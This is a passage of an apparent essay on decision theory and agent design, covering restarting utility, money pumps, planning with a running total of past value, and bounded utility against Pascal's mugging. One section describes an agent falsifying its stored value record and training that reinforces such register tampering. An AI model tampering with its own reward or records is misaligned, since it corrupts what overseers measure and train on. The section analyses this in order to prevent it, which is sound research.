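Edward McClennen, the main defender of resolute choice, also lets the past matter, through the plan the agent made. In a passage Lotito quotes, McClennen describes the resolute agent as treating "evaluation at the initial decision point as dispositive of evaluation in the future". The agent foresees that it will want to swap back, resolves not to, and acts on that resolve.

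Gustafsson objects that it is hard to say what resolve is without making it either irrational or unnecessary. If it means acting against what the agent prefers at the time, then keeping the gamble when the agent prefers the 49 units would be irrational, because its preferences are supposed to include everything it cares about. McClennen's side can answer that keeping to the plan is better than never having adopted it. Gustafsson replies that this comparison was relevant when the agent made the plan, but by the second offer the agent is choosing between the gamble and 49 units, and it prefers the 49.

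Suppose instead that adopting the plan changes the agent's preferences. Gustafsson regards this as a concession that something was wrong with the old preferences, since the agent had to replace them to avoid a loss. The restarting agent would have to start counting the 1000 units again, at least for this decision, and so give up the restarting scheme.

Third, adopting the plan might remove the agent's ability to depart from it, as the ropes did for Ulysses. But this adds a new option to the problem, and someone could charge for it. In the trader's case, the agent will not buy it if the charge is above 33 units.

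The agent might also care about sticking to its plans for their own sake. Gustafsson finds this unreasonable because having made a plan is not in itself a reason to carry it out. This objection seems weaker than the others, since people do value keeping their word, and a promise is also a fact about the past. But an agent with this preference would need to remember its plan and weigh it against later gains, so it would no longer judge options by future value alone.

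These objections concern what is rational for the agent, but a designer has a different problem. A designer can build an agent that carries out its first plan even if its later utility function ranks another plan higher. In the trader's case, counting the past value directly would produce the same behaviour without making the agent act against its own utility function.

### Whether an agent has to agree with its later selves

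Some philosophers deny that rationality requires consistency over time. *Aggregating utility across time* endorses the common view that an agent should treat its future self as it would treat a different agent. Each decision is then a single choice, and the agent has to predict its own later choices as part of its circumstances. The restarting agent would refuse the first swap for the same reason it would refuse to buy a gamble that it knew a thief would steal.

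On this view the later self has no duty to finish what the earlier self began. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* sets out when the two selves might be expected to agree. The agent's basic desires must not change, it must update its beliefs in the standard way, and it must know that it does so and that it will choose rationally. The plans it could rationally choose at the start should then be the same as those it could rationally carry out.

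The desires in this condition are *uncentred*, meaning that they are about complete possible worlds, described without words like "now". The restarting agent always wants the best distribution of value from now on, but "now" refers to a different time at each moment, so the agent's uncentred desires change and it fails the first condition.

The philosopher Brian Hedden, whose argument Gustafsson reports, compares an agent's earlier and later selves to the two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player does what is best for themselves given what the other does, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated, but this doesn't show that either is irrational. In the same way, the earlier and later selves might each choose rationally and together reach a result that both regard as worse.

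Gustafsson answers that the comparison fails for the agents he considers, whose preferences stay the same. Two prisoners face a dilemma because they want different things, whereas successive selves who want the same thing and know what earlier selves chose should be able to coordinate.

This answer does not work against the restarting agent, whose selves do want different things. The earlier self wants the gamble and the later self wants the certain amount. Both would still prefer no trades to two trades, the earlier because 1050 is more than 1048 and the later because 50 is more than 49. Hedden's defence therefore fits restarting utility better than it fits circular preferences, the usual target of money-pump arguments.

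If Hedden is right, the pump does not show that the agent is irrational at any moment. But someone who builds the agent for its lifetime total still loses 2 units, or 33 units of missed opportunity, and has no reason to be comforted that each self acted sensibly.

### Whether foresight is enough protection

The sophisticated agent escaped the trader by predicting its own behaviour. Foresight also protects an agent with circular preferences from the standard money pump. In Gustafsson's example, an academic prefers contract A to B, B to C and C to A. He starts with A, and his dean charges for each exchange. If he knows all the offers in advance, he can see that accepting C and then B would lead him to pay to return to A, so he accepts C and refuses B.

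Gustafsson accepts that a money pump proves little if it depends on the victim's ignorance, since anyone can lose money to someone who knows more. He therefore uses a version in which the agent knows every offer from the start. The academic starts with A. The dean will first offer to let him keep A for a small fee, with no further offers. If the academic refuses, the dean will offer B, and if he refuses that, C. The academic would take C over A at the last offer, so the second offer is in effect a choice between B and C, and he would take B. The first offer is therefore a choice between paying to keep A and ending up with B. He pays the fee, although he could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

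A similar scheme works against a restarting agent with foresight. Suppose the agent already owns the even chance of 180, and the 1000 is still to come. The trader says he will offer 50 units for the gamble, less a fee of 1, once the 1000 has arrived. He also offers to cancel that later trade in exchange for 30 units now.

The agent knows it would accept the later offer and finish with 1049, which has a utility of 0.91297. If it pays the 30 units, it will finish with 970 or 1150, with an expected utility of 0.91327, so it pays. It could have had 1000 or 1180 by refusing to deal with the trader, so it is 30 units worse off however the gamble turns out.

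Foresight protects the agent against one trader but lets another exploit it. A naive agent would not pay the 30, because it expects to keep the gamble. It would then sell the gamble anyway and end up with 1049.

The two agents differ in how much they can lose. Gustafsson shows that an agent with circular preferences can be made to pay more than a million dollars if adding the same small gain to every option leaves its preferences unchanged. In the trader's scheme, the restarting agent would never pay more than about 34 units. Its ranking is consistent at every moment, so others can profit only from changes from one ranking to the next. Over a long life, though, it may go through many such changes.

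### Who would offer the trades

Bales (2023) points out in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* that a weakness will be exploited only if someone knows about it, wants to exploit it and has the means. This is an objection to an argument that advanced AI systems will act as if they maximise expected utility. According to that argument, agents that don't maximise expected utility can be exploited, which makes them less competent. Because developers will put great effort into making advanced systems competent, the argument concludes that the finished systems will not be exploitable and so will behave like expected utility maximisers.

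Bales finds the benefits of immunity smaller than they appear. An agent gains nothing from being immune to trades that nobody will offer. A would-be exploiter also usually has easier methods, such as fraud, threats or knowing more about the stock market, and these work just as well against an agent with perfectly orderly preferences.

Bales also points to institutions that do well despite being exploitable in principle. Company boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even if each member's preferences are orderly. Democracies change their preferences when they change their governments. Bales treats these cases as only suggestive, but democracies resemble an agent whose utility function changes over time, and their success suggests that such an agent can survive among competitors.

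However, Bales notes that ordinary events can lead an agent through the same bad sequence of choices without a trader. This seems the more serious danger for restarting utility. An agent that begins risky projects while it has a lot of income ahead, and cancels them as that income runs out, will pay to set them up and again to close them down, even if nobody knows its utility function.

Immunity also has drawbacks. The effort put into making preferences orderly could be used to improve the system in other ways, and maximising expected utility exactly is computationally intractable if the agent describes the world in fine detail. Bales adds that an AI system with circular preferences may not want a successor with orderly ones, since the successor would use resources to pursue outcomes the first system doesn't want.

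These disadvantages seem smaller for an agent whose utility merely restarts. It already maximises expected utility at each moment, and if its utility depends only on total value, it can avoid the pump by also keeping track of its stock. Its attitude to a successor also differs, because before the 1000 arrive, it would give something up to have a later self that still counted them.

Bales concludes that the argument fails. He expects advanced systems to face, at most, some pressure to avoid exploitation, especially in situations they often meet or where the risk is serious. A restarting agent trained mostly on short, low-stakes tasks might face little of that pressure, because its preferences would seldom reverse during those tasks. Its designers could then miss the problem until a long deployment.

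### Telling a broken plan from an unusual taste

Bales also warns that no sequence of trades by itself proves a violation of expected utility. Suppose someone pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. Their preferences look circular, but they may have wanted a banana at the first time, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third, in which case each trade got them what they wanted.

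An agent that buys a gamble and sells it back has the same excuse. It may have enjoyed owning the gamble while it waited for the 1000 units, and thought the pleasure was worth 2 units. A record of its trades can't rule this out.

An agent's plans show whether its utility restarts or it simply wanted the gamble for a while. An agent that wanted the gamble only for a while would intend from the start to sell it, and would pay nothing to be prevented from doing so. The restarting agent ranks "buy and sell back" below both "buy and keep" and "never buy", and would pay about 33 units to stop itself from buying and selling back. Someone testing a scheme should have the agent rank its complete plans before the first choice and say how much it would pay to commit to the best one, then have it rank the plans again after some expected income has arrived.

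## How to carry accumulated value through planning

The restarting agent sold its gamble because, by the second offer, it had stopped counting the 1000 units it had received. If utility depends only on total value, an agent needs to remember only its stock, the running total, and not when the units arrived or how it earned them. Researchers in control theory and reinforcement learning therefore add this total to the description of the agent's situation and then plan in the usual way.

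### Planning with a running total

In a Markov decision process, let $z$ be the current state, $a$ the agent's action, $r$ the reward that follows and $z'$ the next state. Dynamic programming, introduced earlier and also called *backward induction*, starts from the worth of each final state and works backward.

With a curved utility, the worth of a final state depends on how much value came before it, so the calculation has to run over pairs $(z, s)$ of a state and a stock. Bäuerle and Rieder prove, under some technical conditions, that this finds an optimal policy for any continuous, increasing utility of a finite total:

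1. With no decisions left, give every pair $(z, s)$ the value $U(s)$.
2. With one decision left, work out for each pair and each action which new pairs might follow. The new stock is $s + r$. Average their values, and store the best action and its value.
3. Repeat step 2 with two decisions left, then three, until the first decision.
4. Then act. Look up the action for the current state and stock, take it, add the reward to the stock, and look up the next one.

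If $W_n(z, s)$ is the best expected utility with $n$ decisions left, steps 1 to 3 are

$$W_0(z,s) = U(s), \qquad W_n(z,s) = \max_a\, \mathbb E\big[\,W_{n-1}(z',\, s + r)\,\big]$$

Rewards affect these values only by changing the stock, and the agent applies $U$ once, at the end. If $U$ is affine or exponential, the agent can drop $s$. An agent with a past starts from its actual stock and needs no new calculation, because the table covers every stock. A naive restarting agent in effect uses the same table but looks up the entry for a stock of zero at every decision.

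### The threshold at 12.5 units

Take the earlier choice between 50 units for certain and an even chance of 180 or nothing, with $U(T) = T/(T+100)$. It is easier to work with the shortfall from the maximum, $1 - U(T) = 100/(T+100)$. Writing $a = s + 100$, the agent should gamble when the gamble has the smaller expected shortfall:

$$\frac12\left(\frac{1}{a} + \frac{1}{a+180}\right) < \frac{1}{a+50}$$

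The left side equals $(a+90)/\big(a(a+180)\big)$. Multiplying out gives

$$a^2 + 140a + 4500 < a^2 + 180a$$

so $a > 112.5$ and $s > 12.5$. The optimal rule for the last decision is to gamble exactly when the stock exceeds 12.5 .

Now suppose an earlier decision comes first. The agent starts with nothing and chooses between 12 units for certain and an even chance of 25 or nothing. Backward induction has already settled what it will do next:

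| Result of the first decision | Stock | Second decision | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 50 for certain | 0.3333 |
| 12 for certain | 12 | 50 for certain | 0.3827 |
| 25 | 25 | gamble | 0.4361 |

The first gamble is worth the average of 0.3333 and 0.4361, which is 0.3847, so the agent takes it. If it had to make its second decision without knowing its stock, its best plan would be to take the 12 and then the 50, which is worth 0.3827. The running total therefore changes the first decision as well as the second, because a risk is more attractive to an agent that can adjust to the result. The gain is small, equivalent to a guaranteed total of 62.5 units instead of 62.

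### Rescaling the stock when rewards are discounted

Suppose the agent discounts rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per step, counting from its first moment. It could keep a total in first-moment units, but then it would have to shrink every new reward before adding it. The alternative is to restate the stock in current units after each step:

$$c_{t+1} = \frac{c_t + r_{t+1}}{\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that has just received 9 units moves to the next step with a stock of 10, because a reward of 10 at that step would count for 9 from the start. If $G_t$ is future reward discounted to time $t$, then

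$$c_t + G_t = \gamma^{-t}\,(c_0 + G_0)$$

so the agent can compare whole lives by looking at $c_t + G_t$. Dividing by $\gamma$ increases the weight of the past relative to the present, whereas the fading scheme in the first section reduces it.

The factor $\gamma^{-t}$ does no harm if multiplying every total by $\gamma$ leaves the agent's ranking of gambles unchanged. For an expected utility $f$, this requires a number $\alpha$ such that

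$$f(\gamma c) = \alpha f(c) + (1-\alpha) f(0)$$

for every total $c$. Linear and power utilities pass. A continuous bounded utility passes only if it is constant. If $\alpha$ is below 1, each division of the total by $\gamma$ multiplies its utility distance from $f(0)$ by $1/\alpha$, which eventually breaks any bound. If $\alpha$ is 1, then $f(c) = f(\gamma^n c)$ for every $n$, and this approaches $f(0)$.

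An agent with bounded utility and discounting therefore has to keep the current discount weight $\gamma^t$ as well as the stock. In the running example, the utility of the discounted total is

$$\frac{c_t + G_t}{c_t + G_t + 100/\gamma^t}$$

and the agent should gamble when $c_t$ exceeds $112.5 - 100/\gamma^t$. At 2% a year, this threshold falls from 12.5 at the start to about 1.9 after five years. From the sixth year on, the agent gambles at any stock. Bäuerle and Rieder add such a component to the state for discounted problems. According to *Risk-Sensitive Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes as Fully Observable Multivariate Utility Optimization* (2018), they prove that an optimal policy then needs nothing else from the history.

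### From the worst outcomes to any utility

Bäuerle and Rieder credit the idea of summarising the past for planning to two papers that David Kreps published in 1977. In those papers, utility may depend on the complete history, and a "summary space" holds the part of it that still matters.

The rescaled version comes from work on risk. Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, consider an agent that wants to minimise its average cost over the worst outcomes, say the worst half. This is not an expected utility, but it can be calculated from one. For a total cost $X$ and the worst fraction $1-\tau$ of outcomes, the average is

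$$\min_s \left\{\, s + \frac{1}{1-\tau}\,\mathbb E\big[\max(X - s,\, 0)\big] \right\}$$

For a fixed threshold $s$, the agent only has to minimise the expected cost above $s$, so it can plan backward with the threshold as part of the state. After incurring a cost $c$, it replaces $s$ with $(s-c)/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the discount factor. The new threshold is how much more discounted cost the agent can incur before its total exceeds the original threshold. The agent solves this problem for each possible starting threshold and picks the best starting threshold.

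Bäuerle and Ott give an example of what happens without the threshold. An agent has two steps and discounts the second by 0.4. At each step it can wait for free, with an even chance of slipping into a state where every step costs 1, or it can pay 0.5 to move to safety. It scores each plan by its cost in the worst half of outcomes. The plans "wait twice" and "wait, then pay if still in the first state" both score 0.4, because in that half the agent slips at the first step and pays a discounted 0.4. Paying at once scores 0.5, so the two waiting plans tie for best. But if the agent reaches the last step without slipping and applies the same measure to the remaining costs, waiting scores 0 and paying scores 0.5, so it would reject the payment required by the second plan, which was among the best at the start.

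The restarting problem recurs here because the agent applies its measure afresh to what remains. If the agent instead sets a threshold at the start and then updates it, the rest of an optimal plan remains optimal for the updated threshold. In the second plan, a starting threshold of 0.2 becomes 0.5 at the last step, so a value of exactly 0.5 there does no harm by that standard.

Bäuerle and Rieder extended the approach to general utilities in 2014, and it is still in use. For example, *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) adds a target to the state and gives a final value of 1 or 0 depending only on whether the target has fallen below zero.

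### Which goals the stock makes solvable

The broadest treatment is by Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*. For each state and stock, their planner stores the whole probability distribution of future reward, where Bäuerle and Rieder's stores a single expected utility. The goals it can optimise depend on discounting and on whether the process must end:

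| Setting | Goals the planner can optimise |
|---|---|
| Fixed end, no discounting | Every expected utility of the total, and some goals that are not expected utilities |
| Fixed end, discounting | Expected utilities that meet the scaling condition on $f$ above, among others |
| No fixed end, discounting | Expected utilities that meet the scaling condition and whose slope never exceeds some limit |

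The requirement in the last row is sufficient. Ávila Pires and colleagues show that some condition of this kind is needed, but leave open whether the limit on slope itself is necessary. Suppose utility is 1 if the agent's total is ever positive and 0 otherwise, and at each step the agent can either take a reward of 1 and stop or wait. Waiting doesn't lower its utility as long as it eventually takes the reward, so a planner that breaks ties in favour of waiting may wait for ever. The result is like that of Pitis's agent, which always planned to start work tomorrow, except that this agent's preferences never change.

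When rewards are discounted, Ávila Pires and colleagues' scaling condition also rules out the bounded utility in the running example. They hypothesize that storing the discount weight separately may remove this restriction.

Many of these problems reduce to ordinary reward maximisation. With no discounting, the designer pays the agent the change in utility at each step:

$$\tilde r = U(s + r) - U(s)$$

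Over a lifetime, these rewards add up to final utility minus starting utility, because the intermediate utilities cancel. A standard learning algorithm that maximises expected future reward will therefore maximise whole-history utility, provided the stock is among its inputs. A gain of 50 units earns a reward of 0.333 at a stock of 0 and 0.004 at a stock of 1000. With discounting, the reward is $\alpha f(c_{t+1}) - f(c_t) + (1-\alpha) f(0)$. Keramati and Gutkin had designed the same reward by hand in 2011 for a model of animals that act to keep their internal state, such as hunger, near a set point.

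The reduction works only for expected utilities that meet the scaling condition. If the process has no fixed end, the proof also assumes the limit on slope, which may not be necessary. The reduction can't express, for example, the goal of never finishing below zero, under which any chance of a negative total is as bad as certainty. The distributional planner can still optimise this goal if the process has a fixed end and no discounting.

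The stock can also be a list of several totals. Machina's mother could keep one count of treats for each child, which would let her even out the treats over time. A record of who won the last coin toss is not a sum, so storing it would require a more general summary like Kreps's.

### Experiments with a learned agent

Ávila Pires and colleagues also built a learning agent, DηN, that estimates the distribution of future reward with a neural network. The network takes the current stock as an extra input, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility of stock plus future reward.

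In three of their six experiments, the agent has to reach an exact total. Its utility is $-|T|$, which is highest when the total is zero, so the experimenters set the target by choosing a false starting stock. An agent that starts at −3 should collect 3 units and stop. In a four-by-four grid with one rewarding corner and one penalising corner, the same trained network aimed at eight targets between 7 and −8 and missed each by at most 0.15 on average. In a second grid, where each step of delay halved the value of a reward, the agent learned to wait until collecting the reward would bring it to the target.

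The harder test was the video game Pong, in which the agent had to win or lose by a set margin, with points discounted back to the start of play:

| Target | Average result | Average miss |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.26 | 1.74 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| 0 | −0.23 | 0.29 |
| −1 | −1.03 | 0.19 |
| −2 | −2.06 | 0.18 |
| −4 | −3.97 | 0.14 |

The agent came close to every target except 4. Ávila Pires and colleagues attribute that miss to a lack of useful training data for high scores. They also cut each game from thirty minutes to twenty-five seconds. With a discount factor of 0.997 and fifteen actions a second, a point scored after a minute would have changed the total by only 0.07, too little to teach the agent much.

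In another grid, the agent was meant to seek risk. The riskiest path had a one-in-eight chance of the best total and the same chance of nothing. The agent reached the best total about one time in eight but ended with nothing only about 3% of the time. Once the best total was out of reach, every action had the same utility for the agent, so it moved at random and often reached a safe reward, which could be mistaken for prudence after bad luck.

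These are small demonstrations, and DηN is a proof of concept. None of the tests used a bounded utility, so they give little direct evidence about how well a learned agent would follow a rule like the 12.5 threshold.

### What the extra number costs

The first drawback of tracking the stock is a larger state space. With 100 states and a stock rounded to 1000 levels, a planner has 100,000 pairs of state and stock level to evaluate. This still takes far less computation than planning over full histories. If each of 100 rewards is a whole number from 0 to 10, there are at most 1001 possible totals but $11^{100}$ possible sequences of rewards.

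A learning agent also needs experience at many different stocks, including ones it seldom reaches. In Pong, Ávila Pires and colleagues supplied this experience by rewriting the stocks in recorded games. Because the ball moves the same way whatever the stock, one recorded move can be a valid example for every stock. They could not reproduce their Pong results without this step.

Small errors in an agent's estimate of its stock usually matter little, because they change its decision only near a threshold, where the options are almost equally good. In the running example, an agent with 10 units that believes it has 20 will gamble when it should take the 50, which is as bad as losing half a unit. But an agent with 1000 units that believes it has none will take the 50 when it should gamble, which is as bad as losing about 33 units.

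Errors in estimated utility are more dangerous when utility is bounded. At a stock of 10,000, the gamble is worth 39 units more than the certain 50, but their expected utilities differ by only 0.00004, so an estimation error of 0.001 could easily lead to the wrong choice. A designer can reduce this problem by having the network estimate $(W_n - U(s))/U'(s)$, which is about 49.8 for the certain 50 and 88.4 for the gamble. The planner must convert these estimates back to utility before it averages over different stocks.

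Approximation also caused problems in the experiments. In a task where DηN had to collect a minimum reward and finish quickly, it averaged 11.6 steps when 8 were enough. In a test of risk aversion, it sometimes collected nothing, a bad result at any level of caution. Ávila Pires and colleagues trace this to estimates that made every action look equally good. While the agent moved at random, rescaling made its negative stock grow until no future reward could offset it. At their discount factor, a stock with no new rewards doubles about every 231 steps.

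### When the record is false

The guarantees also assume that the stored number is correct. In the mathematics, the stock is by definition the sum of past value, so it can't be wrong, but a working system keeps it in memory, where a fault, an outsider or the agent itself might change it.

Let $m$ be the recorded stock and $S$ the true stock. One agent maximises the expected value of $U(m)$ at the end of its life, and another maximises that of $U(S)$ and treats the record only as evidence about $S$. If nobody tampers with the record, the two agents behave identically.

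Suppose both agents have a true stock of zero and are about to choose between the 50 and the gamble, but can first write 1000 into the record. The agent that values the record expects a utility of 0.333 if it leaves the record alone and takes the 50, and at least 0.913 if it falsifies the record, so it falsifies it. The agent that values what happened can foresee that its later self would read 1000 and gamble. At its true stock the gamble is worth only 47.4 units, so falsifying the record would leave it 2.6 units worse off than taking the 50. If its true stock were 1000 and someone threatened to erase the record, it would give up about 33 units to protect the record.

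The difference comes from what the utility function takes as input. If one world has always been in its present state and another reached the same state from a different one, a utility function over present states must give both the same value, even if one of them has a thousand good years in its past. Including the agent's memories in the state lets the function distinguish some such worlds, but only by those memories, so a false memory would be as good as a real past. A function over histories can distinguish the worlds directly. Adding the true stock of accumulated value to the state is consistent with this, because that stock is a fact about the past.

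Leaving the past out of the utility function wouldn't stop an agent from deceiving itself if it tries to maximise its own later estimate of its utility, because it could falsify its beliefs about the present instead. To avoid this, the agent should judge each action, including tampering, by what it now predicts will actually happen.

Training can undo that remedy. Suppose a designer rewards the agent with $U(m') - U(m)$ at each step and reads $m$ and $m'$ from a register the agent can write to. Changing the register from 0 to 1000 gives a reward of 0.909, while actually accumulating 900 units gives only 0.9. The algorithm then reinforces tampering, even if the designer meant the agent to value what happened. To avoid this, the designer has to calculate the reward from a record the agent cannot alter.

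An outsider with access to the register can exploit either kind of agent. In the Pong experiment, changing only the starting stock made the same trained network win by two points or lose by four.

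## Choosing without knowing how much value lies in the past

An agent can lose its record of how much value lies in the past, or have good reason to distrust it. This matters if the agent's utility is bounded, because some of its choices then usually depend on that amount.

### Tiny chances of enormous payoffs

The main reason to bound utility is to stop tiny chances of enormous payoffs from determining every choice. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine someone on their deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. Each later offer multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every swap seems worthwhile, but after 50,000 of them the person has less than one chance in $10^{21}$ of surviving the night.

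Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* gives the moral example of a donor who can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research into an exotic form of computing that has a tiny chance of letting blissful lives continue for ever. Maximising expected value favours the research however small the chance. Many economists, including Kenneth Arrow, avoid such results by giving utility an upper bound.

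Beckstead and Thomas call a theory *reckless* if it ranks any sure payoff below a chance, however small, of some large enough finite prize. An expected utility maximiser is reckless exactly when its utility has no upper bound. If its utility is unbounded, some prize is worth more than a million times the sure payoff, so it prefers a one-in-a-million chance of that prize.

Threats work the same way if utility has no lower bound. In *Pascal's mugging*, a case that Eliezer Yudkowsky named and Nick Bostrom developed, a stranger asks for a little money and promises or threatens something enormous. The stranger can always name a harm large enough to make paying the better choice, unless the victim's doubt grows as fast as the threat.

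Unbounded utility also causes a problem in the St Petersburg gamble, which yields 2 units of utility with probability ½, 4 with probability ¼, 8 with probability ⅛ and so on. The gamble's expected utility is infinite, so it is better than every prize it can give, and someone who had just won any of those prizes would swap it for another ticket.

If utility is bounded, the dying person eventually refuses the devil's swaps, but when they refuse depends on their past. Suppose their utility is $U(T) = T/(T+100)$, where $T$ is their total number of good years, past and future, and they have already had $s$ good years. They accept another swap only if their current ticket is for fewer than $899(s+100)$ years. They therefore accept five swaps if $s$ is zero and twelve if $s$ is a billion.

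### From ancient Egypt to one's own childhood

The *Egyptology objection* is that this dependence is absurd. Jefferson McMahan published an early version in 1981, against the view that we should raise the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. On that view, a couple deciding whether to have a child must know whether the child would raise the average. Since the average includes the ancient Egyptians, the couple might have to study Egyptology first.

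Wilkinson makes the same objection to bounded utility in ethics, where the total covers all of space and time. He defends a principle called *Background Independence*, which says that adding the same value to every outcome of two options should not change their ranking. If a theory violates this principle, which option is better today can depend on how well life went in ancient Egypt, which nobody can now affect. Wilkinson thinks we should accept that a tiny chance of a large enough good can beat a modest good that is certain, rather than give up the principle.

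Beckstead and Thomas use distant galaxies to show how strong the dependence can be. In a case with the structure they describe, a galaxy beyond our influence contains $10^{15}$ good lives with probability one half, and otherwise the universe is empty. We can choose between two plans:

- The first creates $10^{27}$ lives here if the distant galaxy is full.
- The second creates $10^{15}$ lives here with a probability of half a trillionth, and only if the distant galaxy is empty.

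The first plan would add a trillion times as many lives as the second and is a trillion times as likely to succeed. But if $U(T) = T/(T+100)$ and $T$ counts lives, the second plan raises expected utility about ten times as much as the first, because it adds lives to an empty universe. A defender of bounded utility can reply that this follows from diminishing returns. Beckstead and Thomas allow that some dependence on remote events might be acceptable, but they find this much dependence deeply troubling.

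The objection also applies to an egoist who has lived so long that they no longer know how happy their early life was. If their utility is a bounded function of lifetime happiness, they can't tell how close they are to the maximum, so they may not know how much to risk for more happiness. It seems odd that they should have to investigate their childhood before deciding what to do next year.

It is less odd for an agent to have to investigate their own childhood than to have to investigate ancient Egypt, since their childhood is part of the life they are trying to make good. A bound on value is also easier to defend for years of one's own life. Beckstead and Thomas are sceptical of a bound even in that case, but they find it less plausible still for other goods. They doubt lower bounds most of all, because further years of a bad life do not seem to become less bad.

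### What it is worth to find out

Suppose the egoist's stock is equally likely to be 0 or 1000, and $U(T) = T/(T+100)$. They again choose between 50 units for certain and an even chance of 180 or nothing.

| | Utility if the stock is 0 | Utility if the stock is 1000 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the 50 | 0.3333 | 0.9130 | 0.6232 |
| Gamble | 0.3214 | 0.9155 | 0.6185 |
| Find out first, then choose | 0.3333 | 0.9155 | 0.6244 |

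Without more information, the egoist takes the 50. Learning the size of the stock of past value before choosing raises expected utility from 0.6232 to 0.6244, because the egoist would gamble instead if the stock turned out to be 1000. They would give up at most about 0.54 units to get this information.

That is a small amount, given that the knowledge is worth about 33 units to someone whose stock really is 1000. But the egoist has to give up the units before knowing the size of the stock. If it turns out to be 0, the research changes nothing, and each unit spent on it matters about sixty times as much as it would with a stock of 1000. If the egoist had to give up units only after finding a stock of 1000, they would give up as many as 33.

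Using the average stock in the calculation gives the wrong answer. The average of 0 and 1000 is 500, and someone who knew their stock was 500 would gamble, because 500 is above the threshold of 12.5. But the uncertain egoist should gamble only if the probability of a stock of 1000 is above 83%. A planner that tracks the stock therefore needs to assign a probability to each possible stock and average the utilities.

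Research is worth doing only if it could change the decision. If the stock were either 1000 or 2000, the egoist would gamble in both cases and so would have no reason to find out which it was. Even great uncertainty about the stock doesn't matter here if every possible value is on the same side of the 12.5 threshold.

### When the answer would not matter

Wilkinson's second argument is against theories that satisfy Background Independence but still reject long shots. Under such a theory, for some sure gain $v$ and some tiny probability $\varepsilon$, a chance $\varepsilon$ of a prize is never better than $v$, however large the prize and whatever the past was worth.

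Now suppose that the value of the past is uncertain and independent of the gamble, and follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. Wilkinson notes that if the curve's scale is at least $v/\varepsilon$ and the prize is large enough, the long shot is at least as likely as the sure gain to reach any given total, and more likely to reach some totals. Even very weak principles of rational choice then favour the long shot.

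Yet the agent knows that it would reject the long shot if it learned what the past was worth, whatever the answer, though it can't act on that conclusion without doing years of research. Wilkinson calls this the *Indology objection*, after the study of India, because archaeologists still have much to learn about the ancient Indus Valley.

An expected utility maximiser does not have this problem. It averages over possible pasts, so an option that is at least as good for every past is at least as good on average. But under Wilkinson's distribution, it still takes the long shot if it always prefers more value to less, even if its utility is bounded. For a one-in-a-million chance to beat a sure 50 units in this way, the distribution's scale has to be about 50 million units. At that scale, the agent thinks there is only a 50% chance that the past's value is within 50 million units of its central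 estimate.

An egoist can usually rule out such a distribution. If there are limits to how long they can have lived and how bad a year can have been, their stock has a minimum. The sure gain then has a higher minimum total than the long shot. The long shot therefore no longer gives at least as good a chance of reaching every total, and the egoist's utility function determines the choice. Philosophers also dispute the wider arguments. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) examines this one and Beckstead and Thomas's argument about distant times and places.

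### A good past makes the agent easier to mug

To deal with threats, the agent needs a utility for negative totals. Let $U(T) = T/(|T|+100)$, which stays between −1 and 1. A mugger demands 5 units and threatens a harm so great that it would push the agent's utility to −1. If the agent pays, it loses only the 5 units. If it refuses, the mugger carries out the threat with probability $p$. Paying is better when

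$$p > \frac{U(T) - U(T-5)}{U(T) + 1}$$

The numerator is the utility of the 5 units, and the denominator is how far the agent's utility could fall. The table gives this probability for several totals. It also covers a threat to take exactly 1000 units and a promise of unlimited good in return for the 5 units.

| Total before the offer | Pays to avoid unlimited harm above | Pays to avoid losing 1000 units above | Pays for a promise of unlimited good above |
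|---|---|---|---|
| −900 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.03% |
| 0 | 4.8% | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| 900 | 0.03% | 0.04% | 0.5% |
| 9900 | 0.00025% | 0.45% | 0.05% |

At a total of 900, utility is nearly flat, so the 5 units make little difference to the agent's utility. This agent can also lose almost twice as much utility as an agent at 0. The 5 units make little difference at −900 too, but an agent there has little utility left to lose, so it is harder to threaten than the agent at 900. It is also easier to tempt, because it has so much utility to gain.

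At any given total, the bound protects the agent, because the agent ignores any threat whose probability is below some threshold, however terrible the threat. But for a large total $T$ the threshold is roughly $250/T^2$, so no fixed probability is low enough for the agent to ignore throughout a long and happy life. If the threat is limited in size, such as a threat to take 1000 units, the threshold falls at first and then climbs back towards 0.5%, the level for an agent with linear utility.

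A mugger can succeed even more easily by casting doubt on the agent's past. Suppose a mugger tells an agent with 9900 units that its happy memories are false and its true total is 0, then offers to extend its life without limit in exchange for 5 units. If the whole story is true, accepting raises the agent's utility from 0 to 1. If it is all a lie, accepting lowers the agent's utility by about 0.000005. So the agent accepts if it gives the story a probability above about 1 in 200,000. If the mugger had made the same promise without questioning the memories, the agent would have needed a probability above 1 in 2000.

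Beckstead and Thomas show that the same thing can happen without a mugger. In their example, a utopia has good records of a happy past, but its historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy theory that an earlier generation forged the records to hide its horrors. One policy modestly benefits everyone alive if the records are accurate. The other gives a similar benefit to only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true.

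Suppose the total is 9900 if the records are accurate and 0 if they are forged, and that the first policy is worth 100 units and the second is worth 1 unit. With the same bounded utility, the second policy is better if the probability that the records are forged is above about 1%.

### Subtracting the past before averaging

The philosopher Mark Colyvan proposed comparing options by taking the difference between their utilities in each possible case and averaging those differences. Since the agent has the same past whichever option it picks, one might hope that the past would cancel out. But when both expectations are finite,

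$$\sum_i p_i\,[\,U(A_i) - U(B_i)\,] = \sum_i p_i\,U(A_i) - \sum_i p_i\,U(B_i)$$

so it makes no difference whether the agent subtracts or averages first. In the egoist's case, taking the 50 is better by 0.0119 if the stock is 0 and worse by 0.0024 if it is 1000. The average difference is 0.0047 in favour of the 50, exactly as before. A bounded utility always has a finite expectation, so this method can never answer the Egyptology objection.

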